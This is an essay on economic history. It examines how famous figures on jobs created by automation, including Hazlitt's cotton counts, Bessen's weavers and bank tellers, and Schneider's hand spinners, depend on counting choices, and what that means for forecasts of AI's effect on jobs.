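# What historical automation job figures leave out, and what that means for AI forecasts

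## The famous figures and how they were made

During the industrial revolution, which began around 1760, British manufacturers switched from hand tools to powered machinery. Cotton changed first. Machines took over spinning, and later weaving, from people who had done both by hand, mostly at home. Yet the cotton trade employed far more people in the 1830s than in 1760, as did Britain as a whole. Economists and journalists have pointed to this outcome ever since when somebody warns that a new technology will leave people without work, and they now do so in arguments about artificial intelligence. They usually cite a headcount, the number of people recorded as employed, whatever their hours, pay or conditions.

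Henry Hazlitt, an American economic journalist, included one of the best-known headcounts in *Economics in One Lesson* (1946). Quiggin (2015), in a reply titled *Economics in Two Lessons*, noted that Hazlitt's book had never gone out of print and had sold more than a million copies. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, also reprinted the chapter on machinery separately as *The Curse of Machinery* (1964). According to Hazlitt, England had an estimated 5,200 spinners using spinning wheels and 2,700 weavers in 1760, a total of 7,900 people producing cotton textiles. They feared for their livelihoods when Richard Arkwright introduced his spinning machine, and it took force to put down their opposition. Hazlitt writes that by 1787 a parliamentary inquiry had found 320,000 people spinning and weaving cotton, "an increase of 4,400 per cent."

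The 4,400 per cent increase is miscalculated. Going from 7,900 people to 320,000 is a gain of 312,100, or about 3,950 per cent. An increase of 4,400 per cent would have taken the total to 355,500, or at least to about 352,000 if the percentage was rounded to the nearest hundred. Hazlitt also gets the date wrong. He has Arkwright inventing his machinery in 1760, but Arkwright took out his patent in 1769. Baines gives the later date in *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835). He also doubts that Arkwright was the inventor, and credits spinning by rollers to John Wyatt of Birmingham, some thirty years earlier.

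Neither mistake weakens Hazlitt's argument much. A rise of 3,950 per cent is still enormous, and a later starting date would mean it happened faster. But the mistakes suggest that people have repeated the figure without checking it.

### Where the cotton figure comes from

Hazlitt gives no source for the count. A few lines further on, though, he cites David A. Wells's *Recent Economic Changes* (1889) as a specimen of old alarm about machines, and quotes three passages from it on shipping, steel and steam power. Wells, an American economist, had printed the cotton figures too, all of them: the 5,200 and the 2,700, the 320,000, Arkwright in 1760, and the 4,400 per cent. Hazlitt's account of the riots against stocking-making machines also follows Wells almost word for word. Both mistakes are therefore at least as old as 1889, and Hazlitt almost certainly copied them. (He was a little unfair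 to Wells into the bargain, since Wells told the cotton story for the same purpose as he did, to show that machinery does good in the end.)

Wells did not say who made the 1760 estimate or which inquiry he meant. He also extended the series to 800,000 people in 1833 and at least 2.5 million by the time he wrote. The 800,000 includes workers in subsidiary trades such as calico printing, while the earlier totals cover only spinners and weavers, so part of that growth comes from a wider definition of the industry.

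An earlier version might be in the work of Jean-Baptiste Say, the French economist, who ran a cotton mill at Auchy in northern France from 1805 to 1812 and published his *Cours complet d'économie politique pratique* in 1828–29. In *Jean-Baptiste Say et la révolution industrielle*, Vigezzi (2014) reviews Say's writing on machines and notes that cotton and printing were the only examples of industrial progress he really kept. Vigezzi reports that Say's own mill grew from 80 workers in 1805 to 450 in 1812, but gives no count of English cotton workers. The parliamentary inquiry is just as hard to find. Baines has an estimate for 1787, but its entry in his table of contents lists the value of the trade and the number of mills, machines and spindles, not workers.

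The figures can be traced back only as far as Wells, who wrote 129 years after the date of the first number. An earlier writer may have had about 352,000 workers in 1787, which would make the 4,400 per cent figure correct. A later writer could then have changed or misread the total without updating the percentage. This is a guess based only on the arithmetic.

### Yarn, cloth and the order of the machines

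The starting count of 7,900 is the employment figure from before the machine, against which people measure later growth. Whether it is believable depends on how people made cloth at the time. Someone first carded the raw cotton, brushing the fibres roughly into line. A hand spinner, usually a woman at home, drew the fibres out and twisted them into yarn on a spinning wheel. A handloom weaver, also usually at home, stretched one set of yarns lengthwise on a loom (the warp) and passed another back and forth across it (the weft). Merchants often supplied the materials and paid for the finished work, an arrangement historians call putting-out. Spinning was the slow part. Lumen Learning's *The British Textile Industry*, a history course text, estimates that it took four to eight spinners to supply one weaver with yarn.

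John Kay's flying shuttle, of the 1730s, worsened the yarn shortage by letting weavers work faster and make wider cloth. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from about 1765, eased the shortage by letting a spinner turn a handle to work several spindles at once. Jenny yarn served for the weft, but the warp needed stronger yarn, which Arkwright's water frame made by drawing the cotton out between pairs of rollers. As Vigezzi explains, the water frame could not run on human muscle. It needed a horse, a water wheel or, later, a steam engine, so it had to be in a mill rather than a cottage. Arkwright and his partners built the first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. English manufacturers, who had relied heavily on linen yarn for their warps, could now make cloth entirely of cotton.

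Samuel Crompton's mule combined features of the jenny and the water frame in the late 1770s, and spun yarn that was strong and fine. Edmund Cartwright's power loom followed in the 1780s, but according to Baines it succeeded only after other inventors had added a machine for dressing the yarn. Spinning was mechanized decades before weaving, and in between, the abundance of machine-made yarn created work for more and more handloom weavers. Any count of cotton workers in 1787 therefore includes many weavers whose trade powered machinery had not yet reached, and is too early to show the power loom putting them out of work.

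The 7,900 figure looks too small because it includes fewer than two spinners for each weaver. By Lumen Learning's ratio, 2,700 weavers would have needed between 10,800 and 21,600 spinners. Linen warps explain some of the gap, because a count of cotton workers would leave out the people who spun flax. But those people were hand spinners too, and all-cotton cloth ended the need for their yarn.

Raw cotton imports provide another check. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history that takes its import returns from the early cotton historian Richard Guest, gives yearly averages of 2.2 million pounds of cotton wool in 1716–20, 4.8 million in 1771–75 and 25.4 million in 1786–90. Imports in 1760 were presumably between the first two figures, so 7,900 workers would have processed between 280 and 600 pounds each that year. In the late 1780s, 320,000 workers would have processed 80 pounds each. Taken at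 face value, the two totals imply that the amount of cotton processed per worker fell by 70 per cent or more just as the spinning machines were spreading. Finer yarn takes more labour per pound, but the likelier explanation is that the two totals cover different kinds of people.

Hand spinners are the obvious candidates for the missing workers. Britain may have had about 700,000 of them across all fibres. Humphries and Schneider observe in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that historians also overlooked them until recently.

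Employment in cotton certainly grew a great deal, but the fortyfold multiple lacks support. Writing in 1835, Baines reported that British manufacturers had used about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year sixty years earlier and used 280 million in his own day. The population of Lancashire, the main cotton region, grew from 297,400 in 1750 to 1,336,854 in 1831.

### Baines's count of 1835

Baines himself, a Leeds journalist and later a member of Parliament, left much better evidence. The government's new factory inspectors gave him their counts of cotton mills and their workers. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) dates the first state-collected factory statistics to the 1830s, so Baines was among the first who could use any. The Victorian Web, an online reference work on nineteenth-century Britain, reproduces his results, though it calls him Andrew instead of Edward.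 He put the total at 724,000 people, with 237,000 in the spinning and weaving factories, 250,000 in handloom weaving, 159,000 in lace-making and embroidery, 33,000 in hosiery and 45,000 in calico printing.

Only a third of the 724,000 worked in factories, and the handloom weavers outnumbered them. Anyone who cites the figure as employment that machinery created is including a quarter of a million weavers who still worked by hand and would later lose their work to the power loom. There is a case for counting them, because cheap machine-made yarn had created much of their work. But the 1835 total predates most of their job losses.

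The quality of the numbers varies too. The factory figure rests on returns, but Baines calculated the calico-printing figure from an estimate of the trade's yearly wage bill, £1,000,000, or £19,230 a week. He assumed that adults and children together averaged ten shillings (half a pound) a week, which gave 38,460 workers. He then raised this to 45,000 because Parliament had since repealed the duty on printed cottons and trade had grown. An assumed average of eight shillings would have given about 48,000 workers before the adjustment, and twelve shillings about 32,000. Unlike Wells and Hazlitt, Baines showed how he reached his figure.

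Baines also knew that his total was incomplete. He named trades he had left out, including bleachers, dyers, machine-makers, packers and seamen, as well as the cotton growers of America, India and Brazil. Elsewhere he estimated that the industry supported a million and a half people, but that figure included whole families. The Victorian Web criticizes him for counting heads and leaving out inflation and working conditions. That is a fair criticism of the 724,000, though his title page does promise an account of the condition of the workers, and he drew on evidence from the commission on children in factories. The 724,000 has a more serious limit for anyone who wants a growth rate, because it covers a single date and comes with no starting count.

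### From one trade to the whole country

A rise in cotton employment doesn't show what happened to everybody else, and recent writers have tended to use national totals. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) says the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. The article responds to warnings that AI could bring mass unemployment, including one from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the rate could reach 10 to 20 per cent. It argues that new technologies have always spread too slowly to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It adds that the mix of British jobs changed little until the 1850s and that unemployment was generally modest.

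A national headcount has an advantage over one for cotton because it offsets losses in one trade against gains in another. It therefore gives some indication of net job creation, which is jobs gained minus jobs lost within a stated industry, area and period. Here the net gain is 7.5 million jobs, or about 167 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year over a century, and a good part of it reflects population growth.

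The 4.5 million, however, is an estimate. Historians have to reconstruct any national total for 1760 from partial records and assumptions about who worked. Britain took its first census in 1801 and had no detailed census of occupations until the mid-1800s, nor did it have the regular household surveys that governments now use to estimate employment. The figure for 1860 is much firmer because there was a census on either side of it. The starting count is again the weaker of the two, and its hardest part to recover is the work that women and children did at home.

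Economists at the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte avoided this difficulty by using census data from 1871 onwards to argue that technology creates more work than it destroys. The later data are better, but by 1871 the spinning jenny was more than a century old and the hand spinners had long gone, so the comparison cannot show what happened to them.

Deloitte's *Machines*, a more recent piece, applies the same approach to over 400 occupations in the United Kingdom between 2004 and 2024. It reports that 3.5 million jobs disappeared and 8.5 million appeared, and that employment rose by roughly 4.5 million, or 16 per cent. The first two figures imply a rise of 5 million, and the article does not explain the difference. It notes that official data track occupations and cannot track the creation and loss of each job. If one firm dismisses a hundred secretaries and another hires a hundred,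 the data show no change. The 3.5 million must therefore be the sum of the falls in the occupations that shrank, and the number of individual jobs that ended was surely larger. Deloitte also says that technology was only one cause among several, along with offshoring, an ageing population and public spending on health, so the 8.5 million is not a count of jobs that machines created.

### The choices behind a job count

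Much of the difference between these figures comes from choices about how to count jobs, not from correctable errors such as a wrong percentage or date. Whoever makes a job count has to decide which industry, area and people to include, what period to cover, what starting count to use, and what qualifies as a job. None of these decisions has a single right answer, but each can change the result substantially, and writers who quote the result seldom mention them.

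The boundary of the industry matters most when a trade is growing by taking work from other trades. If cotton cloth replaces linen and wool, a count of cotton workers includes the new weaver but leaves out the flax spinner who lost her customers. Widening the boundary for only the later year can also exaggerate job growth, as it did when Wells counted the calico printers for 1833 but not for 1787.

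The figures also cover different areas, England in Hazlitt's case and the United Kingdom in Baines's factory returns, and a good deal of the cloth was sold abroad. The English economist John A. Hobson, writing in 1893, thought that if England had made textiles only for its own market, machinery would have caused "a considerable net displacement of textile labor", even after allowing for growth in population and consumption at home. No count can confirm this, because England did export textiles. But English employment figures include work that depended on foreign customers, and they leave out any weavers in other countries whom English cloth put out of business.

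Baines's figure for calico printing combines men, women and children. According to The Victorian Web, Arkwright employed more than a thousand people, and by the time he retired two thirds of them were children. His minimum age for workers was at first seven. A historian who counts only adults, or only men, will get a different trend from the same mills.

The years a job count covers determine which events it includes. A count from 1760 to 1787 covers the spinning machines and the boom in handloom weaving but ends before the weavers' decline. A count that begins in 1871 misses both the boom and the decline.

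A different starting count can change the percentage enormously while hardly changing the number of jobs gained. If each of the 2,700 weavers of 1760 had eight spinners supplying them, there would have been 24,300 cotton workers instead of 7,900. The rise to 320,000 would then be about 1,200 per cent, less than a third of the corrected figure, but the net gain would fall only from 312,100 to 295,700. Very large percentages in this literature often come from a very small starting count, which is often a sign that somebody has missed some workers.

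Headcounts also leave out differences in the work itself. Lumen Learning describes farmers' wives who spun in the off season. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in a passage that The Victorian Web quotes, described a Manchester cotton mill of 1835 where some 1,500 people worked 69 hours a week. A headcount records the woman who spun through the winter, if it includes her at all, as one job, the same as the woman who stood at a machine all year. Leaving her out of the estimated 5,200 spinners of 1760 was an error if the estimate was meant to include everyone who spun cotton for money, but a choice if it was meant to include only people who lived by spinning. Readers of Wells or Hazlitt cannot tell which.

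## Why employment could rise: cheaper goods and a growing population

The cotton trade employed more people after the machines arrived, whichever starting count one uses. Machine-made yarn was much cheaper, so customers bought a great deal more of it. If they had gone on buying the same amount, a machine that let one person do the work of ten would have left nine people with nothing to do.

### How saving labour can add workers

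Suppose that a yard of cloth takes *a* hours of work, that labour is the only cost, and that competition forces manufacturers to pass on every saving to their customers. The price of a yard is then the hourly wage multiplied by *a*, so a machine that halves the labour also halves the price. The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage rise in sales that follows a one per cent fall in price. If ε is the same at every price and wages don't change, sales are proportional to a^(−ε). Employment is the labour in each yard multiplied by the number of yards, which gives

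employment ∝ a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

If ε is 2, halving *a* makes sales quadruple. Each yard needs half the labour, so employment doubles. If ε is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent, and employment falls to about 71 per cent of its old level. If ε is exactly 1, employment does not change.

A real manufacturer also pays for raw cotton, coal and looms. If labour makes up half the price and the other costs don't change, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter. With ε at 2, sales then rise by 78 per cent and employment falls to 89 per cent of its original level. Keeping employment at that original level would require an ε of about 2.4. Employment would be lower still if manufacturers kept part of the saving as profit.

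In the American cotton industry, though, cloth prices did fall roughly in line with the labour needed to make the cloth. In *Automation and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2017) compares output per hour with the ratio of wages to cloth prices over more than a century and reports a correlation of 0.98.

### Work outside the trade

When machines replace workers in one trade, they can still create jobs elsewhere, such as in building the machines. But machine-making is unlikely to replace all the lost work, because a mill owner has little reason to buy a machine if building and maintaining it costs as much in wages as it saves.

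Customers' spending is probably more important. When ε is below 1, people spend less on cloth in total than before, so they have money left for other things, and the producers of those things need workers. The Economist makes a version of this argument against the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how soon or where the new work will appear.

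Machines also create complementary work, because they usually take over some of a worker's tasks and make the remaining ones more valuable. Early power looms did the repetitive motions of weaving, but somebody still had to replace empty bobbins and mend broken yarn. A skilled weaver could mind two looms at first and seven or eight by 1902, partly because weavers had become better at the job (Bessen 2008, *More Machines or Better Machines?*). Sometimes the complementary work goes to a different occupation. Desktop publishing, for example, reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*).

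### American weavers

Bessen's best-known historical example is weaving in the United States. During the nineteenth century, he writes, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong*, a report on his work, says that textile jobs quadrupled. According to Bessen's 2008 paper, a weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one a century earlier. His two productivity figures may differ by a factor of two, because a 25-fold gain saves 96 per cent of the labour, while a 98 per cent saving requires a 50-fold gain.

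Some of the extra jobs came from population growth. Bessen's formula for employment multiplies the cloth bought per person by the population, then divides by output per worker, so a growing country needs more weavers even if each person buys the same amount of cloth. The US census counted 12.9 million people in 1830 and 76.2 million in 1900, nearly six times as many. If textile jobs quadrupled over those seventy years (Techdirt mentions only the century), there were fewer textile workers per American in 1900 than in 1830. But even over the whole century, the population grew only about fourteenfold, too little to offset a 25-fold saving in labour, so Americans must also have bought far more cloth each, as Bessen argues.

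The count of factory workers also leaves out people who wove at home. Bessen estimates that American households wove 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth in 1820, the equivalent of 5,600 people working full time, and very little from 1830 on. Leaving them out therefore hardly affects the measured growth of cotton employment after 1830. But surely more than 5,600 people wove at home in 1820, since few can have woven all year. If each wove for one month in twelve, there were about 67,000.

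Wool and linen are a bigger problem, because American households made most of those fabrics themselves. Bessen assumes that homemade cloth did not compete directly with factory cotton in most markets. But if a farm family stopped weaving linen and bought cotton sheeting, the purchase would appear in his data as new demand for cotton, and the weaving they gave up would not appear. His estimates of ε for the early years are therefore probably too high, though it is hard to know by how much.

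In Britain, a count of factory weavers alone would show employment rising over a period when the total number of weavers fell. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that a smaller number of power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand artisan weavers within a few decades.

### When customers have enough

Bessen does not think this kind of job growth lasts. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Output per hour also rose while both industries were adding jobs, so rising productivity alone cannot explain the losses.

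His explanation is that people eventually have enough cloth. Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs*, a short column on the same research, that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full, and much of the extra cloth went into curtains and upholstery. Prices kept falling, but customers no longer bought so much more in response.

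The model behind this assumes that people have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. They buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, many uses aren't yet worth the price, so a price cut adds a lot of sales. When cloth is cheap, people already buy it for most of their uses, so a further cut adds few.

The mathematics is simplest if the values follow an exponential distribution. At price *p*, people then buy a share e^(−λp) of the cloth they would want if it were free, where λ is a constant. The elasticity, ε, equals λp, so it falls in proportion to the price. Employment peaks when ε falls to 1, and any further saving in labour reduces it. At the peak, people buy about 37 per cent of the cloth they would want if it were free.

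Bessen proves that normal, lognormal and uniform distributions also give an ε above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. Fitting the lognormal version to American data, he estimates that ε fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for motor vehicles. While ε is above 1, faster automation therefore adds jobs faster, though it also saturates demand sooner.

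The model tracks employment in all three industries well, except in recent decades, when imports complicate the figures for cloth and steel. But the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because output per hour rose so steadily that it is hard to separate from the passage of time. When Bessen replaced output per hour with the calendar year in a simpler version of the analysis, the two sets of predictions for cotton had a correlation of 0.971. Railways, cities and incomes were growing over the same years, and any of them could account for some of the rise in demand. He tested for an additional effect of income and found nothing significant, but satiation is still not the only explanation that fits.

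He also looked at computer use in American industries from 1984 to 2007. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to satisfied than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing. In his main estimate, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of jobs a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 per cent a year in other industries, which fits that prediction. The difference was no longer statistically significant when he adjusted for the possibility that growing industries buy more computers.

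### Bank tellers and the choice of dates

The American bank teller is the most popular modern example of automation adding jobs. US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and installed them faster from the mid-1990s. Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time dealing with customers and selling financial services.

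Bessen concludes that the number of teller jobs did not fall, but his figures for urban branches imply a small drop, since 1.43 times as many branches with 13/20 as many tellers each would employ 93 per cent of the original number. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes the national count as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, and uses the example to argue that fears of widespread job losses from AI are probably overblown.

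After 2010 the number of tellers fell steeply. Schickling attributes this to mobile banking, which removed the need to visit a branch. By 2025, 9 per cent of customers mainly used branches, down from 36 per cent in 2007. The writer David Oks gives the same explanation in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), and reports that the number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent.

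The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of bank tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970, before cash machines were common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 560,000 for 2010 and 339,200 for 2025, the latest official count, published in *Tellers*. The 1970 figure may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, but the differences are large enough to show how much the choice of dates matters.

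| Period | Tellers at the start | Tellers at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2010 | just under 300,000 | 560,000 | about +87% |
| 1970–2025 | just under 300,000 | 339,200 | about +13% |
| 2010–2025 | 560,000 | 339,200 | −39% |

The number of bank tellers grew until about 2010 and then fell sharply, so a writer can use accurate figures to show either job growth or collapse, depending on the years chosen. Vice President JD Vance, whom Oks quotes, said that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this false and says there are far fewer, but his figures, such as 164,000 in 2022, cover only full-time tellers. Vance is narrowly right if all tellers are counted and the comparison starts in 1970. However, total US employment has roughly doubled since then, so tellers' share of it has fallen by nearly half.

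Official forecasters were also wrong. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, also headed *Tellers*, counted 608,000 tellers in 2006 and projected 689,000 for 2016 because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. It did warn that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers in the long run. The actual number in 2016, according to the bureau, was 502,700. The bureau now projects 294,500 for 2035, about as many as in 1970. It expects more capable cash machines to contribute to the decline, now that new branches no longer offset the reduction in tellers per branch.

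### Twelve million Britons

According to The Economist, the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, but the population also grew. The article mentions rapid population growth only in its discussion of wages.

The employment rate, here the share of the whole population that is employed, adjusts for population growth. The 1861 census counted about 23.1 million people in Great Britain and 5.8 million in Ireland. The figures for 1760 are estimates. According to Tacitus.nu, a site that compiles historical population figures, those for England and Scotland before the first census are based on the numbers of baptisms, weddings and burials. Demographers estimate that England had a little over 6 million people around 1760. Adding Scotland and Wales brings the total for Great Britain to about 8 million.

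Ireland joined the United Kingdom only in 1801, and estimates of its population in 1760 range from roughly 2.5 to 3.3 million. The Economist's use of "Britons" suggests that its figure excludes Ireland, but 12 million looks high for Great Britain alone, so the calculation is worth doing both with and without Ireland.

| Area | Population, 1760 | Population, 1860 | Employment rate, 1760 | Employment rate, 1860 | Jobs in 1860 at the 1760 rate |
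|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | about 8 million | about 23 million | 56% | 52% | 12.9 million |
| Great Britain and Ireland | about 11 million | about 29 million | 41% | 41% | 11.9 million |

Population growth accounts for practically the whole increase in both cases. If the same share of people had worked in 1860 as in 1760, Great Britain would have had 12.9 million jobs, slightly more than The Economist reports. With Ireland included, the total would have been almost exactly what it reports. (Setting British employment in 1760 against the population of Britain alone, and then adding Ireland for 1860, would show a dramatic fall in the rate, but most of it would come from the change of area.)

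The fall from 56 to 52 per cent is too small to support a claim that machines reduced employment. The 1760 estimate of 4.5 million could easily be 300,000 too high, and in that case the rate hardly fell. A rate based on people of working age would be better, but it would require more estimates for 1760, and many children worked.

Employing a population that had nearly tripled was still an achievement. Ireland's population also grew quickly after 1760, with much less machinery, and reached 8.2 million in 1841. The potato famine began four years later, and by 1851 death and emigration had reduced the population to 6.6 million. A population can grow faster than its means of making a living, and Britain largely avoided that. The Economist can fairly cite the 12 million against the idea that industrialization left Britain with a permanently shrinking number of jobs. But 7.5 million is not the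 number of jobs that machines created, because most people in a poor country have to work at something, so employment tends to grow with the population even without new machinery.

### Employment without the machines

Measuring how many jobs the machines created or destroyed would require comparing employment in 1860 with what it would have been that year without them. A comparison with employment in 1760 would also include the effects of everything else that changed in those hundred years. Nobody can observe a Britain that never mechanized, so any answer depends on assumptions about it.

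The estimated effect of cash machines on bank teller jobs depends heavily on those assumptions. For every 100 urban tellers in 1988, there were 93 in 2004, but that change is consistent with very different effects. If banks would have opened no new branches without the machines, there would still have been 100 tellers, so the machines eliminated 7 jobs. If banks would have opened all the new branches anyway, with as many tellers in each as before, there would have been 143, so the machines eliminated 50. The second case is plausible because deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, as the economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, points out. The machines added urban teller jobs only if banks would otherwise have closed branches or cut staff, which is possible if tellers had become too expensive.

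The uncertainty is far greater for Britain. Without machines, foreigners would have bought less British cloth, so there would have been less work making it, but hand spinners and weavers would have kept work that they lost to the machines. The population might also have grown more slowly, because people tend to marry earlier and have more children when they can find steady work. In that case, correcting for population removes some of the job growth that the machines made possible.

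Economists sometimes estimate a machine's effect on jobs by comparing factories that adopted it with similar factories that did not. This accounts for wars, harvests and anything else that affected both groups. But a mechanized factory can grow by taking customers from its rivals. If it hires fifty people while a competitor closes and dismisses eighty, a study that follows only the surviving factories will record a gain of fifty jobs in an industry that lost thirty.

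## The hand spinners missing from the starting count

Like a study of surviving factories, a count of cotton workers leaves out people who lost similar work elsewhere. Most hand spinners worked in wool or flax. The historian John Styles writes that by 1795 the great cotton-spinning inventions were also in use for short and long wool, flax and spun silk.

In 2026 Benjamin Schneider, an economic historian at the University of Cambridge, published a study of the hand spinners in the journal *Past & Present*. In his summary of the research, *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, he estimates that there were about 700,000 of them around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Nearly all were women, with some children, and spinning was probably the country's largest employment outside agriculture. He concludes that spinning machines left many women with too little work, or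 none, until at least the 1830s. He calls this the largest case of technological unemployment (full or partial lack of work caused by labour-saving technology) examined so far.

### How many people spun

Nobody counted hand spinners at the time, so historians can work backwards from the raw material. They estimate how much fibre Britain spun in a year and divide it by the amount that one person could spin:

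number of spinners = fibre spun per year ÷ fibre spun per spinner per year

Humphries and Schneider used this approach in *Stranded spinsters* (2018), an article in the British Academy's magazine, to calculate that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 spinners by 1750 if all worked full-time. Schneider's figure of 700,000 is for about twenty years later.

Output per spinner is hard to estimate because fine yarn takes much longer to make than coarse yarn. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider discuss a 1715 pamphlet by the wool merchant John Haynes. By his account, a spinner spun about 7 pounds of wool a week for traditional woollen cloth, but just under 1 pound for the finer, lighter kinds. At those rates, one spinner would have needed 34 weeks to spin a standard 240-pound pack for the traditional cloth and 250 weeks for the finer kinds. Any national estimate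 needs an assumption about how much of each kind of yarn the country made.

The historian Craig Muldrew gave an earlier and higher estimate in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’* (2011). He concluded that spinning probably employed over a million women and children by the middle of the eighteenth century and could bring in over 30 per cent of a poorer family's income. Schneider describes Muldrew's research as suggesting that perhaps 10 per cent of the English population worked in spinning by 1770. These figures don't fit together well. England had a little over 6 million people, so a million spinners would have been about 16 per cent of the population, while 10 per cent would have been only about 640,000 people. The lower figure may convert part-time spinners into full-time equivalents, but that is a guess.

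Humphries and Schneider criticize Muldrew for relying on writers such as Haynes, who argued for one branch of the cloth trade and so had reason to exaggerate the work and wages it provided. Their own records suggest that spinners produced less than he supposed. That by itself would raise the estimated number of spinners, since the same amount of yarn would take more of them to make. Schneider's lower total presumably comes from a smaller estimate of the fibre. Some of the new records are from spinning schools and poor-relief accounts, where the spinners may have been slower than average. If so, even 700,000 could be too high.

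In a seminar abstract, *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, Schneider (2024) also gave the figure more cautiously, as "up to 8%" of the population. The 700,000 figure is rough and might be wrong by a couple of hundred thousand in either direction, but an error of that size would not make spinning a minor occupation.

### Work for women from 1770 to 1834

Britain had no national unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources describing the work women could get in particular places. The study's 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, draws more than 2,200 observations from them. Reading so many sources in the same way let him compare the work available at different dates, which he could not have done with a few quotations.

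The series starts with Arthur Young, an agricultural writer who published accounts of three journeys around England in about 1770. Young and his correspondents found plenty of work for women, and reported spinning in more than half of the places they described. But where the machines had already arrived, workers and their families destroyed some of them in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed a tax on the machines, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but according to Humphries and Schneider, the government then did nothing.

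In his three-volume survey of the poor, published in 1797, Frederick Eden covered fewer places than Young and found only a handful where women had little or only seasonal work. Eden was looking for poverty, so this is good evidence that most hand spinners outside cotton had not yet lost their work, though they may already have been earning less. *The Industrial Revolution*, the older history that supplied the cotton import figures, quotes an observer who wrote in 1793 that women and children in Huntingdonshire could have constant spinning work, but that it was "a very indifferent means of employment". It also reports that machines drove out the less skilled spinners at Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire. The rest had to spin finer thread, which took more work per pound but paid the same.

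Some villages were already worse off. Fordham University's *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, an extract from a text of about 1794, explains why women had fewer alternatives than men. The men and boys who combed the wool might find another trade, but day-labourers' wives and daughters had to work at home, and without spinning they could earn money only when there was work in the fields.

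The largest body of evidence comes from 1,563 parishes that answered a questionnaire in the 1830s. A royal commission sent it out while preparing to reform the Poor Law, the system under which each parish supported its own poor. By then, factories had taken over spinning entirely.

| Work for women, as parishes reported it | Share of replies | Approximate number of parishes |
|---|---|---|
| Little or irregular | 34% | 530 |
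| Seasonal | 19% | 300 |
| None | 14% | 220 |

These shares cannot be added together because some parishes reported work that was both irregular and seasonal. If Schneider counts the parishes with no work separately, between 48 and 67 per cent of all parishes that replied reported some kind of shortage.

Schneider also traced changes in the places that Young had described and that later answered the commission. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, and only one had little or irregular work. More than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20 per cent reported seasonal work. Because the comparison uses the same places, these changes cannot be explained by the commission hearing from poorer places than Young had visited.

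Some of the difference between Young's account and the 1834 returns could come from the questions asked. Young was writing mainly about farming and noted women's work as he came across it, while the commission asked parishes about it directly. A village that had always had little winter work for women might have looked fine to Young and still reported a shortage in 1834. Eden's survey makes this explanation less likely, because he too was asking about the poor and found few shortages in 1797. The fall from 40 per cent to nothing is also too large to explain by a change in the questions, especially since other evidence shows that hand spinning did disappear.

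### The corrected count

Hazlitt's estimate of 5,200 spinners in 1760 is about 0.7 per cent of 700,000. Hazlitt, or whoever first made the estimate, counted only cotton spinners, and cotton was then a small trade. That is reasonable in a history of the cotton industry, but it is wrong to present the result as the effect of spinning machines on employment, because the same machines, with some changes, later replaced the spinners of wool and flax.

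The table shows the cotton figures beside Schneider's. The last row takes his estimate that under 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs created directly by the new technologies in 1851, and applies it to Great Britain's population of about 20.8 million that year.

| Group | Area | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinners, from Hazlitt | England | 1760 | 5,200 |
| Hand spinners of all fibres, from Schneider | Great Britain | about 1770 | about 700,000 |
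| Cotton spinners and weavers, from Hazlitt | England | 1787 | 320,000 |
| All cotton trades, from Baines | United Kingdom | 1835 | 724,000 |
| Factory jobs from the new technologies, from Schneider | Great Britain | 1851 | fewer than 208,000 |

Comparing any two of these rows doesn't give a proper growth rate. For example, the drop from 700,000 in 1770 to 320,000 in 1787 doesn't mean that employment fell by 54 per cent, because the later figure leaves out all the women who were still spinning wool and flax by hand. The table does show roughly how much the cotton count leaves out. Baines's total for 1835 is only slightly larger than the number of people who had once spun by hand, even though the population had roughly doubled by then.

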